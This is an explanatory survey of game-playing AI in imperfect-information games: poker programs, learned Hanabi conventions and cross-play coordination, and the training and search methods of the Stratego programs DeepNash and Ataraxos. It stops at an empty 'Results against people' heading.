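The luck adjustment uses a program's estimates of what each hand is worth to cancel out the effect of good and bad cards. Researchers used it for all the matches here except Libratus's. It made short matches far more informative by reducing random variation, which fell by 85 percent for DeepStack.

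The margins can't be used to rank the programs because their opponents differed so much. DeepStack played professionals, but most weren't specialists in two-player poker, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack's margin against those 11 was 394, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them. Libratus played the specialists Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou for 20 days, with a $200,000 prize pool to keep them trying. It beat all four, though its margin against Kim was only 29. ReBeL had a larger margin against Kim, but in a much shorter match.

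All 13 professionals in the larger Pluribus match had won more than $1 million at poker. Separately, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Carnegie Mellon University, where Pluribus originated, described Elias as the holder of the most World Poker Tour titles. Elias lost 40 per hand, which was statistically significant, and Ferguson lost 25, which was not.

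### Poker programs in 2026

Researchers now mostly test poker programs against each other. A yearly competition between programs ended in 2018. Its last winner, a blueprint program called Slumbot, became the usual opponent because its creator let anyone play it online. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45, with a standard deviation of 5. Student of Games beat it by 7, with a margin of error of 3, over 3.1 million hands.

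The current standard for comparison is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program named for "game theory optimal" play. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that makes the program, describes how it combines equilibrium-finding methods with a neural network trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play. Like DeepStack, it computes its strategy during play. It can handle different stack sizes, tournament rules and more than two players. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194, with a margin of error of 41, over 150,000 hands. That is more than four times ReBeL's margin, though Slumbot may not have been identical in the two matches. Li and colleagues, who have no connection to the company, also treat GTO Wizard AI as the state of the art. Language models still lose to it, as a later section describes.

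*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that poker study has shifted towards solvers, the programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. GTO Wizard is itself a training tool for players.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it can fail to profit from someone who makes the right kinds of bet at the wrong frequencies, just as an equilibrium player can against the nit in Kuhn poker. Provost and colleagues point out that a match against it therefore doesn't reveal such errors. A player who scores poorly is making plays that lose to equilibrium, but one who scores well may still be easy to exploit.

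### Where the lists become too long

Most of this depends on poker's small number of private hands. A player has at most 1,326 possible hands, so a public belief state needs at most that many probabilities per player. Zhang and Sandholm count about 1.6 million pairs of hands, few enough to hold in memory. They add that programmers have found shortcuts specific to poker that make computation grow with the number of hands instead of the number of pairs.

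In other games these lists are too long to write down. The input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of private states, and Student of Games also has to list those states. A range for one Stratego army would need 1.4×10³³ entries. In fog-of-war chess, common knowledge can leave as many as 10¹⁸ positions possible. Later sections describe how programs for those games search without such lists.

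Collectible card games have the same problem. In Legends of Code and Magic, a game designed for competitions between programs, each player builds a 30-card deck from 120 cards that the computer generates for that match. A player sees neither the opponent's hand nor the order of either deck. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, puts the number of hidden states at the start of a battle at about 2¹⁰¹, or 2.5×10³⁰. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses each action with a neural network and does no search during play.

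Rubin added search without a public belief state. The program first finds promising plans for its whole turn. To compare them, it samples up to 384 possible versions of the opponent's hand and deck, simulates the opponent's next turn in each, and scores the result with a neural network. It then carries out the plan with the best average score. This is essentially determinization, and it is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, however long it runs.

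The networks were trained to imitate the runner-up from the 2022 competition, using no data from ByteRL's play. In 10,000 games in which both players had the same deck, the program beat ByteRL 51.35 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 50.37 to 52.33. Without search, the same network won 26.8 percent. The program stayed within the competition's limit of 200 milliseconds per move, but it could not have entered as it was because it needed a graphics card and used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, where the competition allows 256 megabytes.

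Most of the benefit from sampling came from the early samples. Using more than about 32 didn't help, but better guesses about the opponent's deck did. In a separate test without a time limit, the program won 50.5 percent of games when it assumed the opponent was equally likely to have picked any card, and 56.6 percent when it assumed the opponent picked cards the way the runner-up did. When Rubin gave it the exact deck, it won 59.6 percent.

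Rubin also measured the properties that Long and colleagues had used to predict where determinization works, and all of them looked favourable for the game. The number of possible hidden states shrinks quickly as players use their cards. Two sampled states usually lead to the same winner, and neither player has a large built-in advantage. As in skat, a program loses little by planning as if it could see everything.

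Rubin tested how easily each program could be exploited by training attackers against frozen copies of it. The attacker eventually won 90 percent of its games against ByteRL, 62 percent against the search program using 16 samples, and 69 percent against the search program using 64. The search programs had the advantage of knowing the attacker's deck, and Rubin trained only one attacker against each. Search made the program harder to beat, but it was still far from equilibrium. With equal decks and each side going first half the time, even a perfect attacker could win only about half its games against an equilibrium player. A better attacker than Rubin's might also win more often against the search programs.

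## How Hanabi players share information through hints and actions

Hanabi players share one score, so they have no reason to keep cards secret from each other, unlike poker players, who give up chips to do so. Each player sees every hand but their own, so together they know all the cards in play. But they have limited means of passing this knowledge on, because each hint uses up a turn and one of a fixed number of shared hint tokens.

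### The price of a hint

A team starts with eight information tokens and earns one for each discard and each completed stack. Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The deck has 50 cards, and the team wants to play 25 of them. When the deck runs out, the two players still hold ten cards between them and can each play only one more. At least eight of the unwanted cards are therefore never discarded, which leaves at most 17 discards. Adding the eight starting tokens and one for each of the first four completed stacks gives 29. The maximum is 25 hints with three or four players and 22 with five.

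Players need two facts to identify a card, its colour and its rank, so 29 hints can't identify all 25 cards unless many of them point out several useful cards at once. People play cards they only partly know. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. On average, players knew 0.88 of the two facts about a card when they played it. When they had a hint token available, they gave a hint on 47 percent of their turns.

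Each hint uses a turn and an information token, and discarding a card to recover the token takes another turn. Discarding can also lower the team's maximum score. If both green 2s are discarded, the green stack can never get past 1, and the team can no longer score the other four green points. Players therefore often use a token to warn a partner about a 5, since each colour has only one.

The hint that conveys the most isn't always the best, as with the two questions about the unknown Stratego piece. Telling one player that four of their cards are blue reveals more than telling another that one card is a 1, but early in the game the second player can put the 1 straight onto a stack. Most games therefore begin with hints about 1s.

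### What a hint implies

Bard and colleagues describe a four-player position that shows how a hint can mean more than its literal content. Alice is to move, followed by Bob, Carol and Dan. The red and blue stacks are empty, the white stack is at 1 and the yellow stack is at 2. Bob holds a playable red 1 and a useless yellow 1. Carol holds a blue 1 and a red 2.

If Alice points out Bob's 1s, he won't know which one to play. She can instead tell him that one of his cards is red. If the only other red card Bob can see is Carol's 2, then taken literally, the hint means his card could be any of nine, only three of which are 1s. Playing it would lose the team a life two times in three. But Bob can ask why Alice chose this hint when she could have told Carol about the blue 1. The most likely reason is that his red card is playable, which makes it a 1, so he plays it. He can also guess that another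 of his cards is probably a 1 that he shouldn't play, since Alice named the colour and not the rank.

Bob uses Bayes' rule to interpret the hint, as Alice did to interpret a bet in poker. If Alice points out a single red card only when it is playable, her hint raises the chance that it is a 1 from one in three to certainty. A poker player tries to make this inference unreliable, but Alice picks the hint that Bob will interpret correctly.

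Alice has an even better move, which players call a *finesse*. She tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. The only 2 that would fit a stack now is the white one, so Carol will probably assume that she has it and play it. Bob can see that the card is really the red 2, which would lose the team a life. Alice would have no sensible reason to mislead Carol unless Bob had the red 1, so he infers that he has it, most likely as his newest card. He plays that card without a hint about it, and Carol's red 2 then fits on top. Alice has used one token to get two cards onto the stacks. But if Bob doesn't know the trick, Carol plays her card and the team loses a life.

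Bard and colleagues point out that even beginners make the simpler inference in their first game. Experienced players write their agreements down. One guide quoted in the paper has a player ask, "Why did B give that clue?" Players on hanab.live use the H-Group conventions, a set of techniques that people learn gradually and combine. Not giving a hint can also convey information. According to *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), players commonly agree to discard their oldest unhinted card, because a teammate would probably have hinted at it if it mattered.

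### One hint for the whole table

A convention doesn't have to resemble ordinary reasoning. The most efficient codes come from puzzles in which people guess the colours of their own hats. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* gives a small example with four players. They agree that, whichever teammate receives the hint, a colour hint means that an even number of the hint-giver's three teammates have a playable leftmost card, and a rank hint means an odd number.

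Suppose the yellow stack is at 2 and the others are at 1. Alice sees that Bob's leftmost card is a red 4, Carol's is a yellow 3 and Dan's is a green 2. Two of these are playable, so she gives a colour hint. Bob, Carol and Dan then each count the playable cards they can see, leaving out Alice's hand.

| Player | Leftmost card | Playable cards the player sees | What the player concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
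| Bob | Red 4 | 2, which is even | Mine is not playable |
| Carol | Yellow 3 | 1, which is odd | Mine must make the total even, so it is playable |
| Dan | Green 2 | 1, which is odd | Mine must make the total even, so it is playable |

Alice has sent one bit, and three players have each learned something different from it, because each already knew the rest of the sum.

*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) extends the code to five players and eight messages. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same four cards. A fixed list of priorities determines each hand's number. A rank hint to the player one, two, three or four seats to the left stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7.

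The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. If the numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2, the total is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left. Each of the other players finds their own number by subtracting the numbers they can see from 6. The last player sees 0, 4 and 0 and gets 6 − 4 = 2, which means "play your third card". If the result is negative, the player adds 8. For example, if the numbers are 4, 0, 7 and 1, the total is 12 and the remainder is 4. The player whose number is 7 sees a total of 5 and gets 4 − 5 = −1, then adds 8 to get 7.

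The advice can go out of date. If the hint tells two players to play their red 2s, the second play will fail, so players follow old advice to play a card only if at most one card has been played since the hint and the team has made fewer than two mistakes. In a million simulated games, this code averaged 23.00 points. A more complicated version, in which players use the numbers to narrow down the identity of one card in each hand, averaged 24.68 and reached 25 in 76 percent of games. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards and then followed simple rules averaged 24.87. No strategy can always score 25, because some deals, such as one with all the 1s at the bottom of the deck, make it impossible.

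A later program that uses such a code, WTFWThat, averaged 24.89 points with five players, slightly more than the cheaters. With two players it averaged only 19.45, since there is just one other hand to describe. The 2015 article suggests that players could learn the simpler version with a little practice, while *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* considers the odd-and-even trick impractical for humans.

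### Programs that learn their own conventions

Bard and colleagues published *The Hanabi Challenge* in 2019 to find out whether programs could learn conventions on their own. They released free software for the game and proposed two tests for a program: playing with copies of itself and playing with unfamiliar partners. Their strongest general-purpose learning program, ACHA, trained for 20 billion turns but scored lower than programs with hand-written rules at every player count.

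A new signal doesn't help until the partner knows what it means. If a program tries one during training, its partner misreads it, the score drops and the program learns to avoid it. Random experiments also make existing signals less reliable, because the partner can't tell a deliberate hint from an experiment.

The **Bayesian Action Decoder**, a learning program from the same period, reduced the blurring by experimenting with whole rules instead of single actions. Each rule sets an action for every hand the player might see, and all players take the current rule into account in their calculations. After each action, the program uses Bayes' rule to eliminate the hands that would have led to a different one. It keeps the result as a shared belief about the cards, much like the public belief state in poker. It averaged 23.92 points with two players, the best result at the time, but its creators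 had not tested it in full Hanabi with more players.

SPARTA, the exact search that Learned Belief Search approximates, starts from a strategy that all the players agreed on beforehand. It tries each legal action on the hands the player might hold, assuming the partners keep to that strategy. If only one player searches, the partners still behave as predicted, so apart from sampling errors the team does at least as well on average as with the agreed strategy alone. Facebook AI (2019) announced SPARTA as the first program to exceed elite human performance, as judged by experienced players who evaluated it.

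Learned Belief Search scored lower when both players searched, but Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, scored higher when the whole team searched. The next section explains the design of Ataraxos. In November, Fan and Farina (2026, *Field-Time Transformers*) achieved higher scores than Ataraxos without search, using a neural network that tracks the history of each colour and each rank separately. The table shows average scores, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets.

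| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat (hand-written hat code) | 19.45 (0.3) | 24.20 (49.1) | 24.83 (87.2) | 24.89 (91.5) |
| ACHA | 22.73 (15.1) | 20.24 (1.1) | 21.57 (2.4) | 16.80 (0) |
| SPARTA | 24.61 (75.5) | 24.61 (74.5) | 24.49 (64.2) | 23.91 (32.9) |
| Ataraxos, no search | 24.454 (69.6) | 24.612 (77.6) | 24.466 (68.5) | 23.485 (26.8) |
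| Ataraxos, all players search | 24.654 (77.5) | 24.863 (89.9) | 24.852 (88.4) | 24.410 (58.1) |
| Field-Time Transformer, no search | 24.777 (84.7) | 24.962 (97.1) | 24.949 (95.8) | 24.864 (88.8) |

Search helped Ataraxos most with five players, where it more than doubled the share of perfect games. The hat code still has the highest average score in five-player games, though the Field-Time Transformer is within 0.03 points of it.

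In all these games, every player was a copy of the same program. The scores therefore show how well a team can share information when all its members use the same conventions, but not whether a person, or even a different program, could understand the hints.

### Codes that strangers can't read

A program that trains with copies of itself can invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". This works between two copies, but a partner who takes the hint at face value, or who uses "blue" to mean the rightmost card, may play the wrong card.

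Researchers use *cross-play* to measure how well agents cooperate with partners they didn't train with. They train several agents separately and then put them on the same team. When Bard and colleagues did this in 2019, the teams scored barely more than zero. Better programs still had this problem. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents that averaged 24.76 with copies of themselves in three-player games, but 3.57 with agents from different training runs of the same program.

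Forkel and colleagues use a small game to illustrate why partners who trained separately can coordinate badly. Two partners each press button A, B or C at the same time. They score 2 if both press A or both press B, −2 if one presses A and the other B, and 1 if either presses C. Training together teaches a pair to settle on A or on B. Neither choice is better, so separately trained pairs will split about evenly between them. Partners drawn from different pairs will therefore average about 0, less than the 1 they would score if either pressed C.

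Other-Play trains an agent to expect this by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable, separately for each partner. In the button game, it sometimes swaps A and B for one player, so a pair that always presses A averages 0 and learns to press C. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so a code that gives "blue" a special meaning stops working during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) treats good cross-play as a necessary condition for playing well with humans, and reports that several other approaches, including training a population of agents, failed to achieve it in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues explain that someone has to tell the program which things are interchangeable, and that separate runs can still reach incompatible solutions.

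Off-belief learning, introduced in 2021, doesn't need a list of interchangeable things. The paper that introduced it uses another small game, which Forkel and colleagues retell. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They score 10 if he is right, −10 if he is wrong, and 1 if he declines to guess. Before he guesses, Alice can signal "on" or "off" without losing points, give up 3 points to show him the pet, or end the game with a score of 1. If she signals "on" for a cat, they score 10 if Bob takes it to mean cat and −10 if he takes it to mean dog. Showing him the pet scores 7 with any sensible partner.

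In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, but assumes that both will play well from now on. A random "on" gives no information about the pet, so no code develops, and Alice learns to give up the 3 points. In Hanabi, this produces a player who takes hints literally. Training then repeats at a higher level, where the agent interprets actions as if the literal player had chosen them. It can now infer that a partner who points out a card probably wants it played, as Bob did with his red 1. Each level builds on the one below, so separate runs tend to arrive at the same conventions. After four levels, the original version averaged 24.10 with copies of itself and 23.76 in cross-play in two-player games.

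### Training with more randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler method, raising the entropy bonus, works better in Hanabi. Many training programs already include this small bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which encourages agents to experiment. The researchers raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players. After training, the agents always took their most probable action, so the randomness didn't hurt their play.

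| Players | Low bonus: with copies | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: with copies | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A different network design raised the cross-play score with five players to 23.59. In the two-player game, agents from different training runs scored almost as well together as agents from the same run, and they scored higher than the best off-belief agents, which reached 24.30.

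A private code helps only if both partners follow it reliably, and a large bonus for randomness prevents that early in training. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the training method, a large enough bonus leads to the same strategy from any starting point, and that this strategy treats interchangeable things alike.

The strategy may be bad, though. Suppose showing the pet loses 8 points instead of 3. Showing it is still the best plan that works with strangers, since it scores 2 and ending the game scores 1. But Alice prefers showing it only if Bob then guesses correctly more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a 3-point loss. The bonus that stops the two from forming a code also makes Bob guess wrong too often, so Alice learns to end the game. The same thing seems to happen in Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden cards. By the time the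 bonus was large enough to close the gap between play with copies and cross-play, the agents could hardly learn the game.

Cross-play usually pairs agents that differ only in the random numbers used in training, which might overstate how well they cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this by training Other-Play agents with 22 variations of the program and keeping the 11 that learned to play competently. In Yokai, partners from the same variation averaged 4.89 and partners from different variations 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. They haven't tested this in Hanabi or with other training methods, and their agents all share a training method, unlike a human partner.

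### Playing with people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues trained networks to imitate the players in about 148,000 games from hanab.live. The imitators coped badly with unfamiliar situations and, on average, scored zero in 71 percent of three-player games. The researchers then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human style. The resulting partners play like humans and use the H-Group conventions, and other researchers can test their own programs with them over the internet. The two-player results from 2025 follow, over 1,000 games for each method.

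| Partner for the human-like player | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Another human-like player | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator of 1,858 human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitator of the same human games, without further training | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. Other-Play had a median score of 19 but averaged below 14 because many of its games ended with very low scores. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a partner for an imitator of the whole dataset instead of a small part of it, the partner scored 22.59, nearly as much as the human-like players scored together. With three players, the best program in the challenge, a language model, averaged 14.62, while the human-like players averaged 20.86 among themselves. Off-belief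 learning wasn't available for three players.

Of these methods, ordinary self-play is the closest to how Ataraxos and the Field-Time Transformer learn, but the table does not show how those two would score with people. The self-play agent was a much simpler network, and Forkel and colleagues found that one training setting can determine whether agents develop a private code or a convention that other agents understand.

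*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a test with real people, in which random usernames hid who was human. Two programs that had learned from human games scored higher with unfamiliar partners than did experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The programs did better with non-experts, while experts clearly did best with other experts, though the number of games in each group was small. According to the paper, many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so they can discuss their games afterwards and perfect their strategies together.

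## How Stratego programs guard their secrets and guess the opponent's

Unlike Hanabi players, who look for moves that a partner can read, Stratego players try to be hard to read, because whatever a move reveals goes to the enemy. Every piece starts hidden, but a player must move and fight to win, so good play depends partly on learning more than one gives away. Two programs that do this well are DeepNash, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022, and Ataraxos, by researchers at four American universities. Ataraxos appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

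### What a move gives away

Battles reveal the most, but the clues from moves add up, because each piece that moves makes those that haven't more likely to be Bombs or the Flag. Perolat and colleagues give a formula for inferring the hidden pieces from this public record. The table shows the probabilities for a Blue army whose 40 pieces are all still hidden, assuming every arrangement that fits the moves is equally likely.

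| Blue pieces that have moved | Chance that a moved piece is the 9 or the 10 | Chance that an unmoved piece is a Bomb | Chance that an unmoved piece is the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 17% | 3% |
| 20 | 6% | 30% | 5% |
| 30 | 6% | 60% | 10% |

A player who moves many pieces therefore reveals little about the strength of those pieces, but a lot about the ones left behind.

Counting leaves out how the pieces behave, so Ataraxos also keeps a record of every piece's behaviour on both sides, using clues its designers chose. The record shows whether a piece has ever approached a revealed enemy piece of a given rank, moved away from one, stood next to one without attacking, or moved up to protect a threatened neighbour. It also includes the probabilities each player would calculate by counting, so Ataraxos can consider what the opponent can work out about Ataraxos's pieces.

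### Giving up material for secrecy

If DeepNash had used its hidden 9 to take the 6 in the game from the first section, the opponent could have chased the 9 with their 10. The capture would also have made the rest of the board safer for the opponent. If no other piece has been revealed, an opposing 8 that attacks a hidden piece that has moved has a 2 in 33 chance of meeting a stronger piece before the 9 is revealed, and a 1 in 32 chance afterward.

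Refusing a capture can also mislead the opponent. Suppose a hidden Blue piece that has moved stands next to a revealed Red 6 and doesn't take it. Seven of the 33 candidates would beat the 6. If Red assumes Blue always captures when it can, Red will rule out all seven. If Red knows Blue's strong pieces pass up the capture half the time, the chance that the piece is one of the seven falls only from 21 percent to 12 percent. Refusing captures can therefore help Blue, but less once Red expects it.

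*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's paper on DeepNash, describes a much larger trade of pieces for information. DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 early, while its human opponent still had all seven pieces ranked 7 or higher. But DeepNash had learned from battles where five of those seven were (the 10, the 9, an 8 and two 7s) and had kept its own key pieces secret. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and it won.

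This information was valuable because, with the opponent's 10 and 9 both revealed, DeepNash's 9 was sure to beat any hidden piece that had moved, and its remaining 8 could at worst tie. The opponent could not attack as safely, because any hidden DeepNash piece that had moved might have been the 9 or the 10.

The 70 percent is DeepNash's own estimate, learned from games against itself, and a single win can't confirm it. Perolat and colleagues describe the lost pieces as sacrifices, but the game record can't show whether DeepNash planned to lose them or was partly unlucky.

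### Bluffing with pieces

In a *positive bluff*, a player treats a weak piece as if it were strong. DeepNash once chased an opponent's revealed 8 with a hidden Scout. DeepNash had already lost its 9, so only its 10 could beat the 8. The opponent concluded that the pursuer was the 10 and tried to lure it next to their Spy, which captures a 10 if it attacks first. The Spy attacked and lost to the Scout. DeepNash had risked only a Scout, and its real 10 was now at little risk except from Bombs and the enemy 10.

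The opponent's guess was reasonable. Suppose the 10 is worth five times as much as the Spy. Attacking with the Spy is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the pursuer is the 10 is more than one in six. If nothing else mattered, the Spy should attack as long as DeepNash chased with a Scout fewer than five times for each time it chased with the 10. As with bets in poker, the bluff works only if DeepNash sometimes chases with the 10 too. One of Ataraxos's creators told Zewe that the more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it.

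In a *negative bluff*, a player handles a strong piece as if it were weak. For example, the 10 might retreat from a 6, as a Scout or a Miner would, so that the 6 follows and attacks it. Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash made negative bluffs and also did the reverse, handling weak pieces as if they were strong. In one game it moved a hidden Scout close to the enemy 10, where it could pass for the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 8 captured a 7 that might otherwise have taken the Scout and exposed the bluff.

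Players who faced Ataraxos or watched its games told Sokota and colleagues that it used some common human bluffs sparingly but tried others that humans consider too risky. They also found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. It kept its Scouts until late in the game, which may be useful because a Scout can cross the board to attack a distant piece and learn its rank while risking only a low-ranking piece. These are impressions, and nobody has measured how much each habit contributes to Ataraxos's results.

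### How DeepNash learned

DeepNash learned by playing against itself. Simple self-play often fails in games with hidden state because the two sides chase each other in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, if one side favours rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and so on without end. DeepMind's method, *regularised Nash dynamics*, stops this by penalising each side for straying from a reference strategy. It repeats three steps:

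1. Choose a reference strategy and change the rewards so that departing from it costs something.
2. Let both sides learn in the changed game until their strategies settle.
3. Make the result the new reference strategy and start again.

If a player makes move a and the opponent makes move b, the player's changed reward is

r − η log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + η log( σ(b) / σ_ref(b) )

where r is the ordinary reward, π and σ are the two players' strategies, π_ref and σ_ref are their reference strategies, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference strategy makes a certain move 10 percent of the time, and a player raises this to 40 percent. Each time the player makes the move, they lose η × log 4, or about 1.4η. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. If both sides settle on the reference strategies themselves, all the penalties are zero and the strategies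 are an equilibrium of the original game.

The penalty discourages the program from moving too far from where it started each round. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* compares this penalty to a technique for minimising errors.

During a match, DeepNash's neural network turned the board and the record of moves directly into a probability for each move, without search or explicit beliefs about the enemy pieces. Anything it had learned about reading an opponent was implicit in that network. Perolat and colleagues argued that modeling the hidden pieces would be ineffective or even impossible, especially early in the game, when a player knows little about them, but Ataraxos does model them.

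### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos also begins with self-play, but it uses two neural networks, one for each phase of the game. The **set-up network** places the 40 pieces one square at a time, giving a probability for each type of piece on each square. The **move network** gives a probability for every legal move and predicts whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The networks train together, with the set-up network supplying the starting positions and both learning from the results. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned set-ups with random ones, Ataraxos improved much less. Random set-ups are weak, and training on them leads the move network to expect pieces in the wrong places.

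In *policy gradient* learning, training raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes how Rudolph and colleagues questioned the long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat this approach in games with hidden state.

Ataraxos prevents cycles with two penalties. One keeps the move network close to a reference strategy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The other keeps each update small by discouraging the network from differing much from the version that played the latest games. The reference strategy never changes, unlike DeepNash's, but the pull towards it weakens during training. The set-up network has a similar incentive to keep its placements varied.

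Sokota and colleagues coordinate the strength of the pull with the size of the updates:

- **Early in training**, the pull is strong and the updates are large. The move network improves quickly, and the pull prevents it from settling on a predictable style.
- **Late in training**, the pull is weak and the updates are small. The network can move away from random play, and small steps keep the weaker pull from letting the cycles return.

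Training took about 42,000 rounds of roughly 5 million moves each. The coefficient that sets the strength of the pull fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, stayed at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds and fell to a twentieth of that by round 35,000.

Sokota and colleagues compare the randomness in the program's strategy to a reserve of energy. If the pull toward randomness weakened too slowly, the program stayed underdeveloped. If it weakened too fast, the program improved rapidly at first but lost its variety, so it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

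Ataraxos still varies its set-ups. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time, so an attacker who finds a cluster of Bombs can't be sure that the Flag is inside. It also flips each set-up left to right at random. Players noticed that it put strong pieces near the front, Bombs in forward rows and the Flag in a back corner more often than people do. They also noticed that its set-ups had less of a pattern.

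### One more training step during the game

Stratego has too many set-ups for a program to list, so Ataraxos uses a belief network to guess the enemy pieces. The network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, like the one in Learned Belief Search. Sokota and colleagues trained it on games that the finished set-up and move networks played against themselves. They randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training so that it would cope better with positions that only a very different player, such as a human, would reach. The belief network has about 57 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the move network.

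Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples possible sets of enemy pieces from the belief network. The number of samples is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 25 legal moves it samples 40.
2. It tries every legal move on every sample and plays on for 39 more moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It scores the positions it reaches with the move network's predictions, and averages the scores for each legal move.
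4. It adjusts the move network's probabilities in favour of the moves with better scores and picks a move at random from the result.

As in Learned Belief Search, the simulated players act only on what each of them could see.

The last step is the same kind of update as in training, but it applies only to the current position. If π(a) is the move network's probability for move a, ρ(a) is the probability under the random reference strategy, and q(a) is the average score on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the new probability is proportional to

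[ exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^α × π(a)^β ]^(1/(α+β))

Here α = 0.002 sets the pull towards random play, and β = 0.02 sets the pull towards the trained strategy. Suppose there are two moves, A and B, equally likely under random play, and the move network plays A 70 percent of the time. If B scores 0.02 higher than A in the simulations, its probability rises from 30 to 53 percent. If it scores 0.06 higher, its probability rises to 88 percent. If β were 0, a lead of 0.02 would make Ataraxos play B almost every time.

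*The Update Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, by Sokota, Farina and colleagues, introduced this way of thinking about search. The program works out how one more round of training would change its strategy in the current position, rather than solving the rest of the game. It can make a larger change than it did in training because its estimates for this position are more accurate and the change can't affect its play elsewhere.

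Sokota and colleagues prove that in cooperative games, the average score can't fall if all players make a small enough update of a similar kind at every decision. This fits with how Ataraxos's Hanabi scores improved as more players searched. The evidence for two-player zero-sum games such as Stratego comes from experiments. In versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe where players can't see each other's marks, searching this way made a random strategy much harder to exploit.

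One update can improve the strategy only by a limited amount, however long the program thinks. Ataraxos's belief network predicts the pieces Ataraxos itself would have after the same moves, and its simulations assume that the opponent will keep playing like Ataraxos. The program therefore does not model how its particular opponent plays.

### What the belief is worth

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of search by turning parts of it off. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64 percent, counting draws as half a win.

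| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 | 2091 to 2100 |
| Search that ignores the opponent's behaviour | 2148 | 2108 to 2188 |
| Search with the learned belief network | 2218 | 2177 to 2266 |
| Learned belief, but no pull towards random play | 2174 | 2138 to 2215 |
| Learned belief, but no pull towards the trained strategy | 1733 | 1701 to 1761 |

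The full search adds 123 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67 percent against the move network alone. About 70 of these points come from the learned belief. The two intervals overlap slightly, and if the errors are independent, the true gain from the learned belief is probably between 10 and 130 points.

The version that ignores behaviour uses the belief that would be correct if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random, so it still rules out a Bomb for any piece that has moved. The 70 points are therefore the value of inferring ranks from the opponent's choices, beyond what the rules reveal. They understate the total value of reading the opponent, because the move network also receives the record of threats, retreats and refused captures, and can use it without search.

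The last row shows why the program limits how far search can change its play. Without the pull towards the trained strategy, search made Ataraxos 362 points worse than it was with no search. The simulations use the move network to play the opponent, so an unrestricted search finds moves that exploit that network's particular mistakes, which other opponents don't make.

Smaller searches kept much of the benefit. Simulating 10 moves ahead instead of 40, with 200 simulations instead of 1,000, gave an Elo rating of 2169 in about a fifth of the time. The full search averaged 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, a graphics processor made for AI, so Ataraxos played faster than its human opponents. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for Stratego because players have to choose many moves at random, which can make differences in skill look smaller than they are.

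### Results against people

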